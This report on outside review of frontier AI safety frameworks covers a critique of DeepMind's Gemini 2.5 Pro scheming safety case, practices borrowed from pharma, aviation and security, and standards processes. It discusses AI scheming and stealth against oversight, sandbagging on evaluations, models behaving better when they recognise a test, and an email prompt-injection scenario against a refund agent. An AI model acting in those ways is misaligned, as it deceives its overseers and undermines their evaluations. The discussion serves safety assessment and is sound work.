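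In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby tell the people who write a case to look for defeaters systematically and record them, in order to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports a view one already holds. Some doubts will remain, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that somebody has to accept these before the case is complete. The same paper describes a way of expressing confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. This method doesn't define how much confidence each one adds, although one unresolved doubt about a central premise can matter more than ten resolved doubts about wording. OpenAI's "11 of 22" has the same limitation.

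### Six people, one day a week

Six people spent about a day a week on the DeepMind review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Their backgrounds included system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, and some had never worked on a safety case before. Barrett and colleagues say they aimed to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who write safety cases.

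Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody simply followed the group. Two reviewers then each examined one branch of the logic before criticising the other's work. Others brainstormed ways the model could cause harm, checked the sources DeepMind cited, or judged the test results. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

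Bloomfield helped to design both the review and the method, so it isn't surprising that the paper recommends the method. Some of its findings are also mainly about form, such as evidence attached to a claim without an argument connecting them. Looking back, the reviewers found that they had already raised many of their main concerns in the first independent reading, and that the more experienced reviewers had found more of them. A company with only a week for a review might do well to hire a few experienced readers.

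The paper lists 20 defeaters and labels ten of them as already noted by DeepMind. For example, DeepMind had written that AI might act too fast for human overseers, that the tests might be too hard or too specific, and that there were few human scores for comparison. The reviewers object that DeepMind left these ten unresolved without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

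### Does severe harm require skilled concealment?

The most important challenge is to step 1, particularly its claim that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. DeepMind reasoned that companies' ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If a company watches its AI at least as closely, the AI would have to be as good at hiding as those people.

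In DeepMind's diagram this became the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", supported by "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues looked for the modelling and examples and found only a short paragraph, which they call an intuitive analogy. They also doubt the comparison with employees, because a model can produce more work than people can realistically check, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once.

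They then offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the reviewers put UK losses alone at an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, which cost it over $460 million. The reviewers say that access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary controls mattered in both cases, and neither required exceptional skill at hiding.

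Knight Capital is a poor example by the reviewers' own standard. They define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. The CrowdStrike outage meets this definition but might not meet DeepMind's, because the company has elsewhere described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

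### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

Both incidents were accidents. Taken literally, DeepMind's premise that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm" covers accidents, and the CrowdStrike incident is a counterexample if the losses count as severe. But DeepMind's supporting paragraph is about deliberate harm, namely sabotage and takeover. A defender could reasonably reply that the diagram is a loose summary, and that no accident shows what an average saboteur can get away with.

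The reply only partly succeeds. If a model deliberately wrote an update with the same fault as CrowdStrike's, the file would be identical, so checks that missed the accidental fault would presumably miss the deliberate one too. The damage would also be immediate, so the model would have to hide its intention only until the update went out, which seems to require much less than top human-level stealth.

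On the other hand, the accidental faults that get through are the few left from a great many mistakes, most of which somebody probably caught. A saboteur has to know in advance which fault will pass the checks, or keep trying, and repeated faulty updates could attract attention. Overseers may also be able to see a plan for sabotage in the model's reasoning, whereas an honest mistake involves no plan.

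The accidents show that a single approved change can do enormous damage under ordinary oversight. This doesn't refute the claim that DeepMind probably meant, but it makes the premise doubtful enough to need evidence, and DeepMind gave very little. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues mention a more relevant third case, in which a trader at the French bank Société Générale deliberately hid unauthorised positions and the bank lost billions of euros. They count it as an oversight failure that did not involve top human-level concealment. One could dispute this, but the question is hard to settle because DeepMind has not precisely defined "top human-level".

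If the stealth requirement fails, DeepMind could still argue that the model lacks the situational awareness needed to cause severe harm, but it would have lost one of its two independent arguments for the safety case's conclusion. A saboteur that must choose the right fault does seem to need some knowledge of its surroundings, but the reviewers object that the company may supply that knowledge itself, for example in the model's instructions or by giving it passwords and broad permissions.

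### Undefined harm and a missing system

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. DeepMind cited it in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, but later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, many of their objections show that it wasn't ready for a use that DeepMind may not have intended. The reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a fault specific to DeepMind.

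The top-level claim, that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is also broader than the argument, which is about severe harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had intended the broader claim and assumed that oversight would prevent other kinds of harm. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives an AI coding assistant too much access, and a colleague approves a change that brings down cloud services for hospitals and airlines. This could happen without stealth or bad intentions on the model's part, so the scenario counts against the broad claim but not against the argument about scheming.

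DeepMind did not define severe harm in the paper, and in other work it left it to society to set the exact threshold. Without a definition, a reviewer can't judge how strong the evidence should be, so the reviewers wrote their own. DeepMind also limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant within DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

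Google DeepMind also did not describe the system its safety case covered. In practice, a model works with instructions, stored memory, tools, monitoring software and human supervisors. The reviewers described the system as 11 components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model itself. For instance, a model tested without memory of past sessions might fail a test of situational awareness, but learn a great deal about its surroundings over a month of real work with stored memory.

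#### How much the tests support the conclusion

Two reviewers judged the test results by asking how much more likely each result (E) would be if the claim (C) were true than if it were false, or P(E | C) / P(E | not C). A ratio near 1 means that the result provides almost no support for or against the claim. They did not publish numbers because the estimates would have been too subjective. They found the exercise valuable as a discipline, though its outputs were "not directly useful".

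The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the tested abilities in real use. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests depended on the model realising that it must change a settings file, so a model could fail all nine because it is bad at editing files. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests really informative. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, which the reviewers considered weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

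They also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Sandbagging is hard to rule out, since a model that can't do a task may fail in the same way as one that is pretending. But DeepMind had raised the problem itself and then treated the scores as good evidence that the model lacked the ability.

### Recommendations and DeepMind's response

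Barrett and colleagues ask developers to give future reviewers a good deal more than a paper. Their main requests are that a developer should:

- state which decision the safety case supports;
- define the harm, the exact version of the model, the tools around it and the people who will use it;
- specify how long the case is valid and what would end it sooner;
- explain which doubts remain and why it accepts them;
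- let trusted reviewers run tests or, failing that, read logs and examples of failures;
- disclose that secret evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument.

They advise reviewers to work out how the system could cause harm before reading the company's analysis, so that the company's assumptions don't limit their thinking. They also suggest naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case used for deployment, so that criticism is less personal and the organisation takes responsibility for the decision.

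The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case say that if they had been working closely with the company, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing descriptions before continuing. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing what DeepMind's staff may already have known. OpenAI's reviewers had an hour to ask questions, and the same with DeepMind could have settled whether "internal deployment" meant the whole of Google.

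A single round of criticism took four person-months, and the reviewers leave open whether anyone could do such work fast enough for a company under commercial pressure. OpenAI's 14-day rule helped keep its review within a release schedule, but the rule applied only to whether a recommendation was feasible. OpenAI's review also had a narrow scope, which left out most of the questions that the DeepMind team asked, including whether the company should deploy the model at all.

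DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, and there is no documented change to the safety case. The reviewers thank Mary Phuong, a DeepMind researcher, for clarifying the top-level claim, but they don't record whether the company commented on their draft. Any change in response to the review would have come late, because DeepMind published the case in May 2025 and expected it to cover immediate successors within four months, while the review came out 11 months later.

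## What academia, technology firms, pharma and other industries each contribute

The reviewers of OpenAI's tests and DeepMind's safety case came from several professions. A label such as "in pharma" is a rough guide to what a reviewer will notice, since it covers both toxicologists and sales managers. The question a reviewer has been trained to ask first is a more useful guide, and it also determines what access they need.

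| Reviewer's background | First question | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research | Does the test measure what the company says it measures? | Test questions, raw scores, and how the company chose them |
| Technology firms | What happens when the system fails in service or somebody attacks it? | System design, permissions, records of past incidents |
| Pharma | Does it work for this particular use, and will it still work after a change? | The stated use, the test plan, a log of changes |
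| Aviation, nuclear power, cars | Which chain of failures could hurt someone, and how often is that acceptable? | The whole system around the AI, failure rates, the company's limit on risk |

These are tendencies, and plenty of people have worked in more than one of these fields.

### Academia: what a score means

Psychologists and education researchers have worried for decades about validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory skill. A reviewer with this training would look for explanations other than laboratory skill. The model may have seen the questions during training or picked up clues from the wording of the answers. It may also know a lot of textbook facts that would be little help at a laboratory bench.

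Each explanation can be checked. If the model memorised the questions, it will do worse when someone rewrites them. If it still beats chance when given only the answer options, it is using clues in the wording. The company can also give the test to novices and experienced laboratory workers. If both groups score about the same, the test doesn't measure laboratory skill. The most expensive check is to have people attempt real laboratory work with the model's help and see whether the test score predicts how well they do.

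Academics, especially philosophers, also have a lot of practice testing arguments. A company might reason that its filter blocked 99% of 1,000 harmful requests, so the model is safe to release. A reviewer looks for a case where the filter does block 99% of requests but the model still isn't safe. That's easy to find here, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and the company may close their accounts, but in either case the 99% figure alone doesn't show that the model is safe. Assurance 2.0, the method used in the DeepMind review, gives reviewers a systematic way to record doubts like this one.

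### Technology firms: what happens in service

A security reviewer often starts with a diagram of how data move through a system and marks each place where untrusted data can enter. If an AI agent reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, the emails are one such place, because an attacker can write instructions in them that the agent might follow. The reviewer then works out the worst the agent could do. Many of the usual safeguards don't depend on the model recognising the trick. The company can cap refunds at a small sum, have a person approve anything larger, and give the agent no access to other customers' records.

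People who run large services also know that testing can miss faults that occur often in use. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 test runs, but it will happen about 1,000 times a day in a service that handles 100 million daily requests. Engineers therefore tend to release a new version to a small share of users, compare its error rate with the old version's, and switch back if it is worse. A reviewer with this background would ask who can order the switch back and how long it takes.

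After a failure, engineers at many technology firms write a timeline from the change that caused it to the service's recovery. They look into why testing missed the fault, why nobody noticed sooner and what made the damage spread. By convention they don't punish the person who made the change, because people who expect punishment leave things out. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar culture for AI developers, borrowed from aviation. It also recommends that developers report incidents to regulators or to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

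Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 safeguards. Between 70% and 91% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and this was the most highly rated measure across several kinds of risk. These ratings are opinions, and they assume that the law would require the measures and that competent regulators would oversee them. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, so the survey gives little idea of how well incident reporting would work among competitors.

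### Pharma: fit for which use?

A drug manufacturer has to show that its equipment works for a stated purpose, not just claim that it works well in general. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the US drug regulator, extends this approach to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

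The draft has seven steps. The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), and rates the risk. It then writes a test plan, carries it out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

The risk rating combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of FDA's two hypothetical cases, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because the decision is based on its output alone. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high because a participant sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.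 The model risk is therefore high.

In the other case, an AI system checks images of every vial of an injectable drug to see whether it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also independently measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the AI's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

FDA rates the consequence of a wrong decision without considering the model, so a company can't lower that rating by showing that its model is accurate. It can, however, reduce the model's influence on the decision by adding other evidence. A reviewer could apply the same reasoning to a safety framework that relies heavily on an automated monitor, and ask what else would catch a problem the monitor missed.

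The test data also have to be independent of the data that shaped the model. FDA suggests, for example, taking test data from a different clinical trial or different batches of product. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. If the model isn't good enough, the company can add other evidence or controls, test more rigorously, or build the model differently. It may also have to narrow the proposed use or give it up.

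#### Change control

Before a drug manufacturer changes a validated process, it describes the change, works out what the change could affect, decides what to retest and gets approval from its quality staff. AI makes this harder because a model's performance can change even if nobody has altered the model. For example, a new lamp above the production line might cause errors in a system trained on images taken under the old one.

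The FDA recommends that manufacturers monitor a model's performance continuously and decide in advance what will trigger a retest. A manufacturer can also agree with the agency on changes it may make without a new submission. Frontier developers could borrow this idea by listing the changes that would invalidate a risk report, such as longer memory or access to new tools. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report included some such conditions, and METR objected when one was missing from the next report.

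A company that has such procedures may not follow them. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write drug specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When inspectors found gaps in its process validation, company representatives allegedly said they hadn't known about the requirements because the AI hadn't flagged them.

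#### Monitoring during and after a trial

Many large drug trials have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. Patients and their doctors often don't know who is receiving the drug, but the committee can find out. It meets at set points, compares deaths and serious side effects between the groups, and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The rules for stopping early because the drug seems to work are strict, since repeated looks at the data make a fluke more likely. With five looks at the conventional 5% level, the committee would see a difference about 14% of the time even if the drug had no effect.

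The committee's advice, like a peer reviewer's, doesn't normally bind the company. But its members see the private data while there is still time to act, under rules written before anyone knew the results. An AI developer could do something similar by showing a few outsiders its test results during training, along with thresholds fixed in advance. METR wanted something close to this when it asked OpenAI for its criteria on biological risk.

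Trials also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be about one in 1,000. Drug companies therefore collect reports of suspected side effects after approval, and regulators can restrict or withdraw the drug. The reports are incomplete because many doctors and patients never send one, and they don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. A frontier developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage because it can count how often people use the model as well as how often something goes wrong.

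### Two drafts from drug regulators

The FDA guidance has been a draft since January 2025, and even the final version will be a set of recommendations. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in mid-2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by November. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner who had championed AI and the agency's chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact for questions, said it was unclear who now leads AI work across the agency. Some of that work continues, and *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency's drug centre plans additional guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

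The European Union's draft Annex 22 would add rules on AI to its guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide Chapter 4, Annex 11 and New Annex 22* lists intended use, data quality, performance measures, change control and human oversight among its main subjects. The draft indicated that manufacturers should not use adaptive or probabilistic models, including large language models, in critical applications, which made it much stricter than the FDA's on this point.

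That restriction may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the public consultation opposed banning specific technologies and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency then held a workshop with academics, industry experts and other regulators on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The agency says on its *Good manufacturing practice* page about the event that it is still considering the results of the consultation. Its questions to the experts included whether guardrails can reliably contain fabricated data and whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

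Scilife, a software vendor, says the agency's inspectors aim to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On 17 November, Pharmaceutical Online still called the text a draft in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A company that cites either document in its framework is therefore relying on rules that could change.

### Aviation, nuclear power and cars: how often is too often?

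Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power analyze failures in two directions. With a fault tree, they start from an accident and trace it back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. With an event tree, they start from one fault, such as a broken pump, and follow what happens if each later safeguard works or fails. If they know how often each part fails, they can estimate how often the accident will happen.

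The US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane, so no manufacturer could confirm it through test flights alone. Engineers have to calculate it instead. If two systems each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But the calculation is wrong if a single burst pipe can disable both systems, so engineers spend a lot of effort looking for shared causes of failure.

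Car engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and whether an ordinary driver could still avoid the accident. Reviewers should likewise ask a company that relies on human oversight of an AI system whether the overseer could still prevent harm, because someone who has to approve 400 actions an hour provides little protection.

#### Carrying risk limits into frontier AI

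Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, have tried to apply these methods to frontier AI. They want a developer to start by setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, preferably stated as a probability and severity per unit of time. One of their examples is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The developer then turns this limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, for example a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* measures how well a safeguard works, for example how often users trick the model into breaking its rules. Each pair works as an if-then rule, and the developer pauses development if the safeguards fall short.

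The two thresholds and the risk tolerance depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. Campos and colleagues think developers currently have few safeguards against the worst risks. A developer that has set its risk tolerance and can't improve its safeguards therefore has to limit the model's capabilities.

One paper gives a fictional example in which a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must maintain a set level of security to keep the chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper's wording is garbled, but this seems to be the meaning.) The difficult part is justifying the 60%. The paper suggests surveying experts on, for instance, which tasks a model would have to master to raise by ten percentage points a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company. This would express expert opinion as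 a number, whereas engineers can measure the failure rate of a pump.

Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously demonstrate that such thresholds keep risk below the tolerance, and that researchers still lack a detailed understanding of how frontier AI could cause harm. So even a developer that adopted the whole framework could not yet show that it was meeting its own risk tolerance.

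The exercise would be worthwhile anyway, because a reviewer can challenge a number much more easily than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimise the risk". If a company says it accepts a 1% chance of a disaster each year, people can argue that this is too high or that the company shouldn't be the one to choose. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, and that companies should set and publish their own only until that happens.

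### An invented case: inspecting a steering part

Suppose a foundry casts a metal part that connects a car's wheel to its steering. It makes 200,000 castings a year, and about one in 1,000 has a hidden crack. At present a person checks an X-ray of each casting. The company wants an AI system to do this alone, and reports that the system found 495 of 500 cracked castings in a test. It asks four outsiders to review the plan. (The company, the reviewers and all the numbers are invented.)

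The academic asks where the 500 castings came from. The company says its inspectors had rejected them over the years. So the test contains only cracks that people can see on an X-ray, and the system might miss far more than 1% of the cracks they can't see. The academic recommends a new test in which staff cut castings open to look for cracks, so that the answers don't depend on X-rays. Random castings would be no use, since 999 out of 1,000 have no crack. The foundry should take them from batches it knows went wrong.

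The engineer from a technology firm asks what the production line does if the system crashes, and learns that it treats "no result" as a pass. If nobody noticed for a week, nearly 4,000 castings would get through without inspection. About four of them would be cracked, twice as many as the company expects the system to miss in a year. The engineer recommends that the line hold every casting that has no result, and that new software run alongside the old version for a while before replacing it.

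The pharma specialist asks what exactly the company has validated. The test used one alloy and one X-ray machine, but the foundry plans to buy a second machine in the spring. She recommends that the company state the approved use in writing and list the changes, including a new machine, that would require a person to take over inspection until the system passes the test again.

The aviation engineer asks how many cracked castings the company is willing to put into cars. After some discomfort, the managers settle on one every ten years. But the AI misses 1% of the 200 cracked castings each year, so two would get through, 20 times the limit. The engineer recommends also checking every casting with ultrasound. If ultrasound misses one crack in 20, and its misses are unrelated to the AI's, the total falls to 0.1 a year, which just meets the limit.

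That result depends on the academic's objection. If the AI really misses 10% of cracks, 20 cracked castings a year will reach the ultrasound check and one will get past it, which is ten times the limit. The total would be about the same if the AI missed only 1% but half of those cracks were also invisible to ultrasound. A company that collected four separate written comments might not notice this connection, so the reviewers should talk to each other after each has read the plan alone.

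None of the four thought to ask what would happen to the human inspector. The unions that Rolls-Royce consulted probably would have.

### Limits of transfer

A general-purpose AI model lacks the defined use of a drug and the endpoints, such as five-year survival, that researchers choose before a drug trial starts. People use the same model to write poems, debug software and ask about pathogens. The FDA's seven steps begin with a specific question, and without such a question a company can't rate the model's influence or the consequence of an error.

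Part of the approach can still work if the company defines a use for each decision instead of for the model as a whole. For example, a reviewer can assess a plan for the company's engineers to use the model as a coding assistant, with specified permissions, until September. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked for this kind of detail. It is much harder for a company to provide for a public release, where it doesn't choose the uses.

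Drug regulators are cautious about applying evidence from one use to another. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the FDA warns that accepting an alternative to animal testing in one review does not mean it has approved the method generally. These regulators also have no finished method for generative AI that other industries could copy. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is seeking views on a "competency-based approach" to medical devices that use generative AI, and the European agency's questions to its workshop included how to validate adaptive models.

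Methods can move between fields. The FDA borrowed the concepts of "question of interest", "context of use" and "model risk" from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices. It took only these high-level concepts and wrote its own list of tests for AI.

A more basic difference is that an AI model might recognise a test and behave better than usual, which was METR's main worry about Anthropic's evidence. Validation in pharma and failure rates in engineering largely assume that the thing being tested won't change its behaviour to pass. Security specialists have more relevant experience, because they are used to opponents who adapt.

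The best-qualified reviewer may work for a competing technology firm. A rival could exaggerate a fault, or overlook one that its own product shares. The company under review would also have good reason to withhold its most sensitive information. Such reviews are still possible. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published the results of safety tests they had run on the other's models. But a rival is better suited to answering a narrow technical question than to judging whether the company should release its product.

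Academics are less likely to be competitors, but many have never had to run a large system or meet a release date, so they may recommend an excellent study that would take a year. They are also easy to find, and a company that invites well-known experts may end up with too many of them. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 40.8% of the experts came from academia and 39.5% from non-profits. The researchers list the shortage of people from industry as a limitation.

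### What published reviews record

Most of the contributions described above are potential ones. There is much less evidence of what each profession has added to a company's safety framework. Rolls-Royce and OpenAI haven't published enough about their reviews for readers to match every contribution to a profession.

The best evidence comes from the cancer specialists who adapted Rolls-Royce's framework. They added a warning about alert fatigue, probably because of their experience working in hospitals.

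In other cases, a reviewer's skill doesn't match the type of organization they work for. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticized how Anthropic worded its staff survey, which is the kind of objection one would expect from a university expert on surveys. A company that wants this kind of criticism should choose reviewers more by what they have found before than by where they work.

The consultation on Annex 22 provides some evidence about industry as a whole, although it concerned a regulator's draft and not a company's framework. The documented contribution was an argument for loosening a restriction. That argument may be right, but many of those making it would have to follow the rules. Comments are also hard to trace to particular firms, because the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* encouraged representative organisations to submit their members'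 comments together.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) workshop may leave a better record. EMA asked the lead speaker on each topic to present points of disagreement with other experts and the reasons for them, and it expected to produce a report. If the report records those disagreements and who held each view, readers will be able to compare what academics, industry experts and regulators contributed.

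## How formal standards development compares

Committees that write international standards must record every comment they receive and how they responded. Few companies do this when outside experts review their AI safety frameworks. A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or guidance, adopted by a recognised body under published consensus rules. ISO and IEC, which produce many of the world's technical standards, run a joint committee on AI. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, so an engineer who wants to change a draft normally goes through her country's body.

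The latest edition of the ISO/IEC Directives sets out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO (2026) told its committees that the new rules would apply from 5 October 2026.

### From proposal to publication

A project begins with a proposal, preferably with a first draft attached. The committee's participating members, the countries that have agreed to take an active part, normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also name experts to do the work. A country that votes against has to give a reason, or its vote doesn't count.

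Experts in a working group develop the text until they agree on it. The committee then circulates the draft for written comments for at least eight weeks and has to respond to every comment. The chair decides when there is consensus, which means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard, but they can't veto the draft.

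Next comes the enquiry stage, in which all the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments. The second condition can block a draft that has more than two-thirds support. Suppose only 24 participating members vote, 17 for and 7 against. The draft fails despite 71% support, because 29% of the votes are against it. If six other countries also vote in favour, the opposition falls to 7 out of 30, or 23%, and the draft passes.

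A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and usually holds a final six-week vote with the same two conditions, after which nobody may make technical changes. A project that hasn't reached this final stage within 36 months is automatically dropped from the programme, unless the committee obtains its single extension of up to 12 months. Within five years of publishing a first edition, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it.

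### One comment, two routes

Suppose a draft standard says that a competent person must oversee the AI system. A hospital engineer has watched colleagues click through hundreds of alerts and thinks this is too weak. She proposes that organisations plant known errors among the system's outputs and limit each overseer's workload to a level at which they still catch 95% of them. A company has also asked her to review its private framework, which has the same weakness, so she sends it the same comment. (The engineer, the draft, the company and the figure are invented.)

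| | Standards committee | Private peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Her national body has to agree to put the comment forward | She emails it to the company |
| Discussion | Experts from several countries; small firms object to the cost, and somebody asks why 95% | The company's own staff, perhaps with her on a call |
| Outcome | "The organisation shall consider the overseer's workload" | The full test, a weaker one, or nothing |
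| Reply | A written response, which the committee's members can read | Whatever the company chooses to tell her |
| If she disagrees | Her country can vote against the draft and repeat the objection, which the committee must answer again | She can argue, and go public if her contract allows it |
| Time | Probably a year or more | Possibly a week |
| Reach | Every organisation that adopts the standard | One company |

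The committee has weakened her idea, though the question about the 95% was fair and she might not have had a good answer. The company could start planting errors next week, but it could also forget about her email without any outsider knowing.

ISO/IEC requires the secretariat to circulate comments and responses to committee members and national bodies, but does not require it to publish them. Anyone can read METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports, but only people involved in the standard may be able to read the engineer's objection. If she first raises it at the final vote, the committee will mark it "noted for future consideration", and the next revision could be years away.

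### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their main standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements cover how an organisation runs itself, not how well its AI performs. It has the same structure as ISO 9001, the standard for quality management.

Senior managers have to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation has to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It also has to monitor the results, carry out internal audits and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The organisation compares its safeguards with this list and has to justify any control it leaves out. Similarly, a Rolls-Royce team may skip a step if it explains why.

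However, ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own risk criteria. The invented foundry in the previous section could accept one cracked steering part every ten years, or 20 every year. Either limit could satisfy the standard, provided the foundry had assessed the effects on drivers, documented its decision and followed its own procedures. A frontier developer could meet the standard with a threshold for biological risk that most biologists would consider reckless. The standard has no test for a model to pass, so a certificate is poor evidence of how much risk a company accepts, and outside experts still need to review the company's limits.

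Standards emphasize procedure partly because committees find it easier to agree on than numbers. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, a post from the GPT-4 period by a member of a European standards working group, explains why numbers are difficult, using ISO 26262, the standard under which car engineers rate severity, exposure and control. The post argues that nobody understood language models well enough to rate how severe a failure could be, and that the models had too few separate parts for engineers to work out the exposure from each. It adds that engineers could probably estimate human control, but that companies were reducing it.

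Developers now test their models much more thoroughly, but in 2026 METR still couldn't tell whether Anthropic's tests would have detected hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6. A standards committee can't settle that question by voting.

### Europe's late standards for the AI Act

The European Union wants standards that do more than ISO/IEC 42001, because companies are supposed to use them to comply with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows it meets the parts of the law it covers.

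JTC 21 missed the deadline. None of its drafts for this purpose reached the enquiry stage until the end of October 2025, when the one on quality management did. The committee wrote a new text instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard is built around an organisation's own objectives, which doesn't fit well with the AI Act's focus on harm to people's health, safety and rights.

In the same month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let JTC 21 publish standards after a successful enquiry vote, without a second vote, and to have small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. These measures save months, but countries lose the chance to vote on the revised text. Having fewer people write the drafts also makes the process a little more like a company writing its own framework.

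The EU has also changed the law. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which had been due to begin in August 2026, would now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, would now start on 2 August 2028.

The missing standards were one of the main arguments for the postponement. Unlike a late peer review, a late standard can delay companies' legal duties. Companies with staff on the standards committee may therefore have a reason not to hurry, though the difficulty of the subject could easily explain the delays by itself.

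European standards bodies can finish an AI standard when more of the practice it covers already exists. In January 2026, Help Net Security reported that ETSI, a telecommunications standards body, had released a standard on AI security (*A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*). Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to retirement. The standard combines established cybersecurity practice with measures against newer attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data.

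### Aviation's first standard for machine learning

Aviation has far more experience with safety standards than the AI industry, but its standard for AI has still been slow to develop. In June 2019 SAE International, an engineering standards body based in the United States, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114. Its purpose was to work out how a manufacturer could show a regulator that a system using AI is safe.

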